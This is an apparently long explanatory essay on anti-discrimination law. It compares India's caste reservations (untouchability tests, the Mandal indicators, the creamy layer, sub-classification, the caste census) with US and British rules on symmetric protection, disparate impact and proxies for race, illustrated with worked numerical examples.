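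In *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh*, the Supreme Court of India (2024) drew on Uma Ramaswamy's 1986 study of two Dalit castes in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. The Malas were traditionally weavers and the Madigas worked with leather, a lower-ranked occupation. The two castes lived in separate hamlets and drew water from separate wells. Ramaswamy found that the ranking carried over into schooling, jobs and politics. Between 1961 and 1971, the share who could read rose from 10 to 12.9 per cent among Malas and from 5.1 to 6.2 per cent among Madigas, so the gap between them grew.

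Suppose an employer in 1971 wanted a clerk who could read, and had no views on leather work. Of every 1,000 Malas, 129 could read, compared with only 62 of every 1,000 Madigas, an impact ratio of 0.48. The clerk's salary then paid for the clerk's children to stay at school, and those children were more likely to be Malas. A gap that began with contempt for a trade could therefore pass from parents to children even if nobody still held that contempt.

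The figures can't show how much of the gap the Madigas inherited and how much came from people still shunning them. Shunning certainly continued elsewhere. A survey of 1,589 villages in Gujarat, in the west, found that lower-ranking Dalits could get water in the homes of higher-ranking Dalits in only 12 per cent of the villages.

In the United States, the Federal Housing Administration began insuring mortgages in 1934, which made them cheaper, but it mostly refused to insure them in Black neighbourhoods. By the time Congress outlawed housing discrimination in 1968, many white families owned homes that would gain value for decades. In 2022 the median white family had about $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $45,000, according to the Federal Reserve. Housing is only one cause of that difference, but when a lender requires a large deposit from every borrower, a borrower's ability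 to pay it depends partly on what their parents were able to buy.

### A marker that is right half the time

The effects of past disadvantage pass unevenly through families, so a group will include people who escaped them. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, group A has 300 members, half of whom never learned to read well because their families had no access to good schools. Group B has 700 members, a fifth of whom also read badly. The town therefore has 290 weak readers, 150 in A and 140 in B.

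The town council can't test everybody, so it offers lessons to everyone in A. This reaches 150 of the 290 weak readers, or 52 per cent. Half the people it invites don't need lessons, and it misses all 140 weak readers in B. Still, if the council had invited 300 people at random, it would have reached only about 87 weak readers.

Defenders of group categories can reply that this example counts only a disadvantage that some members have escaped. Suppose landlords, shopkeepers and police officers in the town treat members of A worse on sight. A doctor in A gets the same treatment as a labourer, because strangers can't see her degree. If that treatment counts as a disadvantage, all 300 members are disadvantaged and the council has wrongly marked none of them. By using membership as its marker, the council now identifies 300 of the 440 disadvantaged people, or 68 per cent. If strangers recognise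 only four in five members, 30 of the 150 good readers in A escape both disadvantages, so the council wrongly marks 30 people rather than 150.

The reply is a good one where people act on what they see, but it doesn't help the 140 weak readers in B or show that the doctor needs reading lessons. Membership of A is a good marker of bad treatment by strangers but a mediocre marker of bad schooling, so the council has to decide which it is trying to put right.

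An employer can use the same correlation to keep people out. In *The State Shall Not Discriminate*, Panda and Khan imagine an Indian college that wants students with high marks and finds that applicants from certain castes and regions usually do better. They argue that although caste and birthplace would be useful proxies in selection, using them can still be unjust, because applicants enter the competition with different disadvantages and deserve to be treated as individuals. In the invented town, an employer who refused everyone in A would cut the share of weak readers among his candidates from 29 to 20 per cent, but he would also turn away 150 people who read well.

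### The tests for untouchability

India reserves a share of government jobs and college places for groups officially classified as disadvantaged. The Scheduled Castes are mostly castes that others treated as untouchable (Dalits), the Scheduled Tribes are mostly indigenous communities, and the Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are castes and communities that rank above the Dalits but well below the highest castes. Unlike "sex" or "race" in a Western statute, these categories name the people who the government thinks were disadvantaged in the past.

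British officials drew up the first lists, and they had trouble separating caste from poverty. In 1917 the education commissioner, Sir Henry Sharp, compiled a list of "depressed classes" that mixed hill tribes, so-called criminal tribes and communities that were despised or badly educated. Two years later a committee on voting rights narrowed the category to untouchability. J. H. Hutton, the official in charge of the 1931 census, supplied nine tests for identifying these classes.

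Most of the tests concerned everyday contact. Census officials had to find out whether barbers and water-carriers who served higher castes would also serve the caste in question, whether a higher-caste Hindu could take water from its members, and whether its members could use temples, wells and schools. Another test was whether higher-caste men would treat a well-educated member of the caste as their equal. Two more were whether the caste's low position would disappear if its members were not poor and illiterate, and whether it would disappear if they had a different occupation.

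The test about the educated man addresses the same problem as the example of the doctor in group A. If men with the same schooling still look down on the educated man, poverty can't be the reason. In 1932 another committee therefore excluded Hindus who were poor but whom nobody regarded as untouchable.

Officials found that untouchability varied from place to place. In Assam, in the north-east, a ferryman from one low caste refused to row a passenger from a lower one, because the custom was to hand such passengers the paddle and let them row themselves across. Three committee members thought untouchability in the proper sense existed only in Madras, Bombay and the Central Provinces. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who later helped write India's constitution, argued that it was harsher in some places than in others but rested everywhere on the notion that contact with certain people was beneath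 one's dignity. The colonial government issued a list in 1936, and independent India largely copied it in 1950.

### Mandal's eleven indicators

The government could not use untouchability to identify the Other Backward Classes (OBCs), who by definition had not suffered it in the same form. It rejected a first list, from 1955, because the list lacked objective tests. The Backward Classes Commission (1980), usually called the Mandal Commission after its chairman, B. P. Mandal, then surveyed 405 districts, nearly all of India's, and used the results to devise eleven indicators.

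According to the Supreme Court of India's *Indra Sawhney v. U.O.I* (1992), a caste could score 3 points on each of four social indicators, 2 on each of three educational indicators and 1 on each of four economic indicators, for a maximum of 22. A caste with 11 or more points counted as backward. One judge in the case wrote "22 points or above", but this was a slip, because he went on to discuss backward castes with 11 to 15 points.

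The table scores an invented caste of potters. "Average" means the average for its state.

| Indicator | Weight | The potters | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others consider the caste socially backward | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Members live mainly by manual labour | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Marriage before 17 is well above average | 3 | No | 0 |
| Women's participation in work is at least 25% above average | 3 | No | 0 |
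| Children who never attended school: at least 25% above average | 2 | 40% above | 2 |
| Children who drop out: at least 25% above average | 2 | 26% above | 2 |
| People who finished secondary school: at least 25% below average | 2 | 20% below | 0 |
| Family assets: at least 25% below average | 1 | 30% below | 1 |
| Families in makeshift houses: at least 25% above average | 1 | 10% above | 0 |
| Over half of households fetch water from more than half a kilometre away | 1 | No | 0 |
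| Households borrowing for daily needs: at least 25% above average | 1 | 15% above | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | | **11** |

The potters barely qualify. If a few more of their children stayed at school and the drop-out rate fell to 24 per cent above average, they would lose two points and their place on the list. Women's work counts as a sign of disadvantage because poor families needed women's wages, while families with higher standing often kept women at home.

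The commission weighted social standing well above money. A caste that met only the four social indicators would score 12 and pass, even if it were as rich and well educated as any other in the state, while one that met every educational and economic indicator but no social one would score 10 and fail. The commission was looking for what the constitution calls "socially and educationally backward classes", so poverty alone was not enough to qualify a caste.

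The final list was less exact than the scoring suggests. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mandal Commission Report*, the survey covered two villages and one urban block in each district. The commission added data from the 1961 census, existing state lists and its members' own knowledge, and arrived at 3,743 castes. It also included some Muslim, Christian and other non-Hindu communities, such as those whose ancestors had been untouchable before converting. A later commission, whose findings appear in SabrangIndia's *Criteria for Identification of Backward Sections among Religious Minorities*, complained that the OBC lists relied heavily on subjective assessments and that communities had got onto them too easily.

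The Mandal Commission put the OBCs at about 52 per cent of India's population, yet they held only 12.55 per cent of the central government jobs it surveyed. Scheduled Castes and Tribes, who already had reservations, were 22.5 per cent of the population and held 18.71 per cent of the jobs. The commission used its indicators to decide who got a quota, but it recommended 27 per cent for OBCs because the courts had capped all reservations at 50 per cent and 22.5 per cent was already reserved for Scheduled Castes and Tribes.

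### The creamy layer

When India's Supreme Court upheld the quota for Other Backward Classes (OBC) in 1992, it told the government to exclude the "creamy layer", meaning OBC members who had advanced so far that they no longer shared the group's social position. Economic success was supposed to disqualify someone only if it was great enough to have raised their social standing too. Under the rules that followed, the children of senior civil servants generally lose their eligibility because of a parent's post, and others lose it because of family income or property.

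Whether the same should apply to Scheduled Castes is still disputed. Petitioners now before the Supreme Court want poorer candidates to come first within every reserved category. Roy's *Centre opposes income-based quota within reserved categories* reports that the government opposed the petition in August 2026, quoting the 1992 judgment's remark that the creamy layer discussion "has no relevance" to Scheduled Castes and Tribes. LiveLaw's *'Reservation Not Only Based On Economic Status'* (2026) reports that the government also argued that reservations are based on historic factors and social backwardness.

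The 1992 remark is weaker support than it sounds. According to the lead opinion in *Davinder Singh*, it left the question open because the 1992 case concerned only OBCs. Later rulings conflict. The government relies on one in which the court refused to apply the rule to Scheduled Castes and Tribes, but a 2018 bench accepted it for them, on the ground that people who can compete as equals no longer need reservation. In *Davinder Singh*, Justice Gavai, with two colleagues agreeing, said that states must find a way to identify a creamy layer among Scheduled Castes. He thought the criteria should differ from those for OBCs, but did not say what they should be.

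The two sides disagree mainly about whether success ends the disadvantage. A Dalit civil servant can pay for her daughter's tutors but may not be able to stop a landlord from turning the daughter away because of her surname. Hutton's old question about the educated member of the caste would be worth putting to a large sample of people today, since the case for a creamy layer is strong if most educated members are now treated equally and weak otherwise.

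### Dividing the Scheduled Castes

The creamy layer rule removes successful individuals. States have also tried to address differences between whole castes on the same list, such as the Malas and the Madigas. In 1975 Punjab gave half of its Scheduled Caste quota to two of the worst-off groups, the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs. After the Supreme Court struck down a similar law from Andhra Pradesh in 2004, Punjab's scheme was struck down too. Punjab passed a new law in 2006, lost in court again, and appealed.

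In August 2024 seven judges ruled by six to one in *Davinder Singh* that states may sub-classify the Scheduled Castes, meaning divide them into smaller groups for reservation. The majority relied on studies like Ramaswamy's and on the colonial records, which showed that untouchability had varied in severity from the start. They reasoned that being on the same list does not make these castes alike in other ways.

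Justice Trivedi dissented. The constitution lets the President draw up the list, but only Parliament can change it. She thought a state that favours some of the listed castes is in effect tampering with the list. The majority answered that dividing the quota does not remove any caste from the list.

Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories* sets out the conditions a state must meet to favour some castes within a reserved category. The state needs data showing that the favoured castes are more disadvantaged and less well represented than the others. It can't give them every reserved seat or create a separate quota for each caste. It also has to look at the kind of jobs each caste holds and not just the number, because equal headcounts would hide the difference if one caste filled the junior posts and another the senior ones.

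Excluding a creamy layer and dividing a group both make the marker more precise, but both can miss more people. Suppose an income test in the invented town removes 100 good readers from A and, by mistake, 10 weak ones. Suppose also that A contains a caste of 100 people, 80 of whom are weak readers.

| Who gets lessons | People invited | Weak readers among them | Share of the town's weak readers reached |
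|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A | 300 | 150 (50%) | 52% |
| A without its creamy layer | 190 | 140 (74%) | 48% |
| Only the worst-off caste in A | 100 | 80 (80%) | 28% |

The income test looks good here only because it makes few mistakes. Inviting only the worst-off caste leaves out 70 weak readers elsewhere in A, which is a good reason for the Court's refusal to let one caste take every seat. None of these schemes reaches anyone in B. India addressed that gap in 2019 with a separate quota for "economically weaker sections", open only to people outside the groups that already had reservations. Panda and Khan note that the Supreme Court split over whether the quota could lawfully exclude poor people from the disadvantaged castes.

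Several states have acted on the 2024 ruling. Telangana divided its Scheduled Castes into three groups in April 2025, and put the Madigas and the Malas in different groups. Karnataka's government says it has also introduced internal reservation, according to Prokerala's *K'taka govt moves SC against HC verdict quashing SC/ST reservation hike* (2026). The Pioneer's *SC sub-categorisation only after talks* (2026) reported in July that Maharashtra had a committee's report but no bill, and was asking for objections.

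Karnataka has also exceeded the 50 per cent cap. It raised its quotas for Scheduled Castes from 15 to 17 per cent and for Scheduled Tribes from 3 to 7 per cent, bringing its total reservations to 56 per cent. Siddesh, in *Karnataka High Court strikes down law enhancing SC/ST reservation*, reports that the High Court rejected the increase in October 2026. The state has appealed. The case concerns the size of the quotas and doesn't affect the power to divide them.

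### Counting castes

A state that must prove one caste is worse off than another needs to know how many people belong to each, but India has no recent count for most castes. Since independence, the census has counted Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not other castes. The Mandal Commission relied on the 1931 census for its estimate that Other Backward Classes made up 52 per cent of the population.

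The 2027 census will include a question about caste for everyone. The government published the questions on 14 August 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026). The count was due to start in September in snow-bound northern areas and take place in the rest of the country in 2027. Officials expected to record whatever people answered, rather than have them choose from a list of castes.

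The answers will need a great deal of sorting. When officials asked about caste in a separate government survey in 2011, they recorded some 4.6 million different names, because people gave sub-castes, clans and surnames, with many spellings. Chandramouli (2026), who ran the 2011 census, warns in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* that counting caste in India is not simple, and wants a law to govern how officials collect and use the data.

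A caste name alone doesn't show whether someone belongs to the Other Backward Classes (OBCs). Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, points out that "OBC" is an administrative category, which governments have defined partly by caste. To identify OBCs, officials would have to match each answer to a list, and the central government's list differs from the states' lists. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, predicted in July that OBCs and people outside the reserved categories would remain invisible in the results, even though the government had revived the caste count to show them. He will be right if officials can't match the answers to the lists. If they can, states will at last be able to compare each caste's share of jobs with its share of the population.

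## Should the law protect every group alike, or only disadvantaged ones?

Most bans on discrimination give symmetric protection, covering men as well as women. Asymmetric protection covers only the disadvantaged group. India's caste reservations, for example, help only the groups on an official list.

If the word "race" in a statute names groups, a white worker has as good a claim to protection as a Black worker. If it marks past disadvantage, white workers need little protection, and the law could let employers favour Black applicants to offset that disadvantage.

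In 1970, a Texas trucking company accused three workers of stealing antifreeze, then fired the two white men and kept the Black man. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, protects white workers on the same terms as everyone else. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had won the school segregation case Brown v. Board of Education, wrote the opinion.

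### Two readings of equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws". Under the anti-classification reading, government may not sort people by race, whichever race benefits. Under the anti-subordination reading, government may not help keep a group in a lower position, so a rule's effect on the group matters more than its wording. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, fits both readings. Driver (2024) points out that separate schools classified pupils by race and also suggested that Black people were inferior.

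Supporters of anti-classification distrust claims that sorting people by race serves a good purpose. Southern officials said segregation was good for both races, and judges may be wrong about which racial policies are benign. A rule against all racial classification also gives each person, whatever their race, their own claim to equal treatment. A white applicant whom a college rejects because of her race had no part in running segregated schools, and she may be poorer than the applicant admitted in her place.

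American courts have largely adopted this reading. According to the legal scholar Roosevelt, they apply strict scrutiny to all racial classifications, so the government needs a compelling purpose and a closely fitted way of achieving it. They apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to classifications by sex. A state can therefore defend a scheme that favours women more easily than one that favours Black people, even though Congress proposed the amendment just after the abolition of slavery.

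In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), Owen Fiss argued that courts should strike down state practices that worsen or prolong the low position of a "specially disadvantaged group". Such a group must have an identity that matters to its members, which people with overdue library books, for example, do not have. It must also have long been at the bottom of society and have little political power. Black Americans were his main example. Judges at the time mainly checked whether a classification fitted its purpose. Fiss objected that this test treats a preference for Black applicants as the same sort of problem as a ban on them, and that it works poorly for rules that never mention race.

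Under Fiss's principle, a city would have to justify a police entrance test that far more Black than white applicants failed, even if nobody meant any harm. The Supreme Court decided otherwise that same year in *Washington v. Davis*. Black applicants had failed a test for the Washington police about four times as often as white applicants, but the Court held that this did not violate the Constitution without proof of a discriminatory purpose. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* explains that the ruling stopped courts from correcting the lasting effects of earlier discrimination unless a statute or regulation required them to.

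Fiss's view has the advantage of distinguishing policies that exclude a disadvantaged group from policies that include it. In a 1995 case about road contracts, the Supreme Court insisted on applying the same scrutiny to both. Justice Stevens protested that this ignored "the difference between a 'No Trespassing' sign and a welcome mat". His comparison is persuasive about the government's motives, but less persuasive to a bidder who loses a contract because the government favors another group.

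The two readings are also harder to separate than they look. Balkin and Siegel (2003), in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, argue that concern about group status has shaped what courts regard as a classification in the first place. In Oneonta, New York, in 1992, an elderly woman described her attacker as a young Black man with a cut on his hand. The police tried to question every Black male student at the local college, then stopped non-white people in the street to look at their hands. A federal appeals court held that this was not a racial classification because the police were following a description, a ruling that anyone who objects purely to sorting people by race should find hard to accept.

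### The case for symmetry

Laborde (2024), in *Structural inequality and the protectorate of discrimination law*, asks whether dominant and dominated groups should get the same protection. She bases discrimination law on structural inequality, which many institutions and habits produce together. On a theory like this, losing a job because of one's sex is usually one of several connected setbacks for a woman, but may be the only one for a man. That is a good reason to consider her case more serious, but a weaker reason to give him no claim, since he has lost the same salary for an equally bad reason.

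Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, argues that a ground of discrimination doesn't require a disadvantaged group. It is enough, in his view, that the trait is generally morally irrelevant and that many people regard those who have it as unequal. Such attitudes can hurt members of both advantaged and disadvantaged groups. When Stephen Wiesenfeld's wife died in childbirth in 1972, the government refused him the benefit it paid to widows raising a child. The rule cost him money, but it rested on the idea that a wife's earnings hardly mattered to her family. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1975, and working women gained because their contributions now earned their families the same protection as men's.

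Asymmetric protection also requires someone to decide who is disadvantaged. Fiss's critics asked whether the elderly, disabled people, gay people and the poor would qualify, according to Boston Review. Asian Americans are a hard case because Congress barred most Chinese immigrants in 1882 and the government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, yet Asian Americans now have a higher median household income than white Americans. That figure also hides large differences within the group, since Indian Americans have much higher incomes than Burmese Americans. Under a symmetric law, a court only has to ask whether race was the reason for the decision.

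People may also be more willing to obey and pay for a law that protects them too. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, found that the votes of the Supreme Court's swing justices on race-conscious policies reflected a similar concern about social division. But resentment of a law is a poor test of whether it is just, since many white voters also resented the end of segregation.

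Another worry is that special protection gives people a reason to preserve the categories. In 2015 hundreds of thousands of Patidars, a fairly prosperous farming caste in Gujarat, rallied to demand inclusion in India's Other Backward Classes. But higher castes shunned Dalits long before officials listed any castes for protection.

These arguments are strongest for direct discrimination, where a court can examine one person's complaint without deciding whose group is worse off. They are much weaker as reasons why a government must never direct help to a group that needs it.

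### Where British law treats groups differently

Disability law in Britain and the United States is openly asymmetric. Employers may favour disabled people and must make reasonable adjustments for them, which often means treating a disabled worker differently from everyone else.

Susan Archibald swept roads for Fife Council in Scotland until a complication of surgery left her almost unable to walk. The council let her apply for office jobs but made her compete for them, and dismissed her after she had applied for more than 100 without getting one. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the duty to make adjustments could include moving her into a suitable post without a competitive interview. A rule that required equal treatment of disabled and non-disabled applicants would have prevented such a move.

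The drawback is that claimants must first prove they are disabled, whereas women who sue for sex discrimination rarely have to prove that they are women. In 1999 twin sisters with severe short sight lost a case against United Airlines, which had refused to hire them as pilots because of their eyesight. The US Supreme Court held that they were not disabled, because they could see well with glasses. Congress widened the definition of disability in 2008, partly because of this ruling.

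Age discrimination law may protect people of every age or only older people. The American statute on age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 and over, and since a 2004 ruling an employer may favour a 60-year-old over a 45-year-old. The British statute protects the young as well.

British law bans discrimination against people of any sex or race, but it permits limited help for disadvantaged or underrepresented groups. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, an employer choosing between two equally qualified candidates may prefer the one from such a group, which the Act calls positive action. The employer must compare the candidates individually and may not have a policy of always preferring the group.

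In its 2017 recruitment, Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interview as equally qualified, then gave preference to those from underrepresented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had turned down, won a discrimination claim in 2019. The tribunal did not believe that so many candidates could be equally qualified. The law's permission to prefer underrepresented candidates in a tie probably makes little difference to most hiring, because employers who rank candidates finely will seldom find a tie.

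### Harvard's applicants and an Ohio official

American law now leaves less room than British law for racial preferences. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), the Supreme Court held unlawful the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which treated race as one factor among many. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." He also criticised the universities' racial categories, because "Asian" covered both South and East Asians and it was unclear where Middle Eastern applicants belonged.

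Justice Jackson, dissenting in the North Carolina case, replied that "deeming race irrelevant in law does not make it so in life". The majority did let universities consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, including any discrimination she has faced, provided that they credit her own courage or determination and not her race. Universities cannot infer from the race box an applicant ticks that she has faced discrimination.

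Two years later Jackson wrote a unanimous opinion in favour of a majority-group plaintiff. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth prison service. She applied for a promotion that went to a lesbian. Her employer then demoted Ames and gave her old post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances", meaning evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority.

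In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that extra requirement. Title VII protects "any individual", so the first stage of a claim is the same for everyone. Ames still had to prove that her sexual orientation was the reason for her employer's decisions. Under the ruling, courts may not require more evidence from heterosexual plaintiffs, even if employers discriminate against them less often than against gay people.

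### The retreat from disparate impact

A symmetric ban on direct discrimination can conflict with a duty to avoid unequal results. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. Twenty-five of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Candidates who had expected promotion, nearly all of them white, then sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated by race, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

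President Trump's government has used this conflict as its main argument against disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to stop relying on it. The Justice Department quotes the order's complaint that disparate impact creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, objects to the pressure on employers to decide by race. Its argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, and that the government may not push employers into race discrimination that it may not practise itself.

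The Office would therefore presume that tests and background checks are related to the job. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office would also require workers to give stronger evidence about what caused the gap and about alternatives.

The concern about pressure is reasonable, but the proposed presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute. In 1991, Congress put the burden of proving that a practice is job related on the employer, after the Supreme Court had placed it on workers. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) makes this objection and adds that disparate-impact law protects workers of every race and sex. If an employer drops an unnecessary credit check, a white applicant who fell behind on a student loan benefits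 too. An employer can often avoid New Haven's problem by checking a test before anyone's promotion depends on it.

Agencies have been removing disparate impact from their rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a repeal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed on 23 July, with immediate effect and no public comment, ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The health department has also issued a final rule removing disparate impact, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

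In lending, a rule that ends disparate-impact liability under the federal credit regulation took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Casey (2026) reports in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* that fair housing groups had sued in May to block it. In January, the housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House its plan to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

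The practical effect depends on who can still sue. The text of Title VII lets workers bring disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But Title VI has no such text, and in 2001 the Court ruled that private people could not sue to enforce agencies' disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. If a school's discipline policy leads to many more suspensions of Black pupils without proven intent to discriminate, parents now have little federal law to use. State law may still help them. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group.

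### When is a first-generation preference a stand-in for race?

After SFFA, a university might look for disadvantage directly, such as by favouring applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college. This seems to avoid the problem with group categories, because a cleaner's daughter who is white gets the preference and a surgeon's son who is Black does not. But first-generation status correlates with race, and a university may choose it for that reason, which could make it a proxy, or stand-in, for race.

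In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) compares three accounts of what makes a trait a proxy. On a statistical account by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a trait is a proxy for race if it predicts what the decision-maker wants to know only because it correlates with race. On a historical account, past discrimination must explain the trait's link to race. On the account in US constitutional law, the decision-maker must have chosen the trait because of that link. The Supreme Court used this last test in 1979, when it upheld a lifetime preference for veterans in Massachusetts state jobs. Nearly 98 per cent of veterans were men, but the Court found that legislators had acted in spite of the effect on women, not because of it.

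The first two cases in the table are Hellman's, and the third applies the same accounts to the first-generation preference.

| Case | Statistical | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer's algorithm uses membership of a support group for a genetic disease. Is this a proxy for genes? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A bank's algorithm uses postcodes to predict who will repay. Is this a proxy for race? | No, because postcodes also reflect wealth | Yes | No |
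| A university favours first-generation applicants to admit more minority students. Is this a proxy for race? | No, if it predicts hardship within each race too | Yes, if past discrimination explains the link | Disputed |

Hellman doesn't think ordinary usage can settle which account is right. To call a trait a proxy for race, in the sense that matters, is to say that courts should treat it as they treat race, and that requires a view about why race is protected. Someone who objects to racial classification itself has reason to worry about a first-generation preference with a racial aim, but someone who objects to subordination has much less reason, since the preference doesn't hold a disadvantaged group back.

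The federal government has taken the stricter view. In a memorandum of 29 July 2025, which Hellman quotes, Attorney General Pam Bondi told universities and other recipients of federal money that neutral criteria are unlawful if they function as proxies for a protected characteristic and the recipient intends to advantage or disadvantage people by that characteristic. Her examples were "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting. On this view, if two colleges adopted the same preference for first-generation students and admitted the same people, only the college that wanted more Black students would have broken the law.

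In *Proxy Discrimination and Public Contracting*, Somin and Wilcox (2025) defend a similar position on government contracts. They think Supreme Court precedent already forbids officials to replace racial preferences with proxies, and they prefer programmes that support entrepreneurs of every background. In *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, their colleague Culver (2025) lists income and ZIP code among the proxies that institutions have used since SFFA. The objection to disguised quotas is serious, but if a university's wish for a fairer racial mix is enough to invalidate its preference for poor students, it could lose the measure that most directly identifies disadvantage.

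Courts haven't gone that far. In 2020, Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam, reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school, and gave credit for low family income. The share of places offered to Asian American applicants fell from 73 to 54 per cent, while the share for Black applicants rose from about 1 to 7 per cent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. Justice Alito dissented from that decision, and the Office of Legal Counsel now cites his dissent.

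### How much racial diversity income can restore

Even where a preference for poorer applicants is lawful, it usually recovers only part of the racial representation that a racial preference produced. Suppose a college with 1,000 places admitted 120 students from a minority group under a racial preference, and would admit 50 with no preferences. The minority makes up 15 per cent of the population. Forty per cent of its members are poor, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else, so it accounts for only 26 per cent of poor people.

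If the college reserves 200 places for poor applicants and fills them in proportion, 52 go to the minority. At the old rate of 5 per cent, minority students get 40 of the other 800 places, for a total of 92. To get back to 120, the college would have to reserve about 333 places. If schools are worse in minority areas, so that only 18 per cent of the poor applicants with good enough grades belong to the minority, it would have to reserve about 538.

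Studies of real admissions data support the same conclusion. Sean Reardon and colleagues (2018) simulated selective colleges and found that preferences based on family income, education and occupation could not alone produce as much racial diversity as race-based preferences. They came close only when colleges also spent heavily on recruiting minority applicants, a practice the July 2025 memorandum might put at risk. In the Harvard case, an expert for the plaintiffs modelled a large boost for poorer applicants and an end to preferences for the children of alumni and donors. In that model, the Black share of the class fell from 14 to 10 per cent, while the Hispanic share rose from 14 to 19 per cent.

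California offers a longer test, because its voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996. Zachary Bleemer (2023) found that the earlier preferences had raised the enrolment of underrepresented minorities at the University of California by more than 20 per cent. A later guarantee of admission for top students at each high school raised their enrolment by less than 4 per cent, and a broader review of each applicant's circumstances raised it by about 7 per cent at the campuses that used such a review. Neither policy did much for lower-income students, so these results are weak evidence about what a large, direct preference for poor applicants would achieve.

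Considering wealth in admissions would probably reproduce more of the racial mix than considering income, because Black families typically own much less than white families with the same income. But colleges would have to ask about house values and savings, which families find harder to report accurately than a salary. No financial measure would identify a surgeon's son whom a landlord turns away because he is Black, so a ban on discrimination still needs race as a category even if an admissions office can do without it.

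## Why does the same trait divide people in one place and not in another?

A landlord who turns people away for being Black is using a trait that also affects how employers, police officers and neighbours treat them. If he turned people away for having green eyes, they would be annoyed, but their eye colour wouldn't affect how anyone else treated them. Race, unlike eye colour, is socially salient where he lives. Holroyd, in *The social psychology of discrimination*, uses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which a group is salient when seeing someone as a member strongly affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life.

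Women are a salient group on this definition because being seen as a woman matters at work, in dating, at the doctor's and on the street at night. Dentists are not, because being a dentist rarely matters outside the dental surgery. A salient group need not be disadvantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can also treat its members unusually well, so men and white people can qualify too.

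How much a trait stands out depends on the place as well as the trait. An employer in Gujarat may recognise an applicant's caste from her surname, while an employer in Norway would probably see only an Indian name.

### What salience does in the definition of discrimination

Lippert-Rasmussen first defines discrimination very broadly, as treating one person worse than another because of a property that the discriminator thinks only the first person has. This definition covers an employer who rejects unqualified applicants and a judge who convicts only the guilty, so Lippert-Rasmussen narrows it with two more conditions.

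On this account, treating someone differently because of a property counts as discrimination only if two conditions hold. First, the property must be membership of a socially salient group. Second, either the person acts from dislike of the group or a belief that its members are inferior, or acts of this type make the group worse off or would do so if they were common. By the second condition, a man who turns down another man's advances because the other is a man does not discriminate, but a lone Catholic employer who refuses to hire Protestants out of hatred does, even in a country where Protestants run nearly everything.

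Ferracioli's review of Lippert-Rasmussen's 2014 book, *Born Free and Equal?*, describes a case that the salience condition excludes from discrimination. An admissions officer has a soft spot for people from Omaha and unjustly admits one of them over another candidate. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this is wrong but not discrimination, as it would have been if the officer had preferred the applicant for being white. Lippert-Rasmussen's 2025 book, *Wrongful Discrimination*, still defines group discrimination by socially salient groups.

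### The applicant with attached ear lobes

Ferracioli replies with the case of a search committee chair who dislikes attached ear lobes. He thinks an applicant who has them is slightly better than the other candidate, but he hires the other candidate because he fears feeling uncomfortable around the applicant. People with attached ear lobes aren't a salient group anywhere, yet it seems natural to say that the chair discriminated against the applicant.

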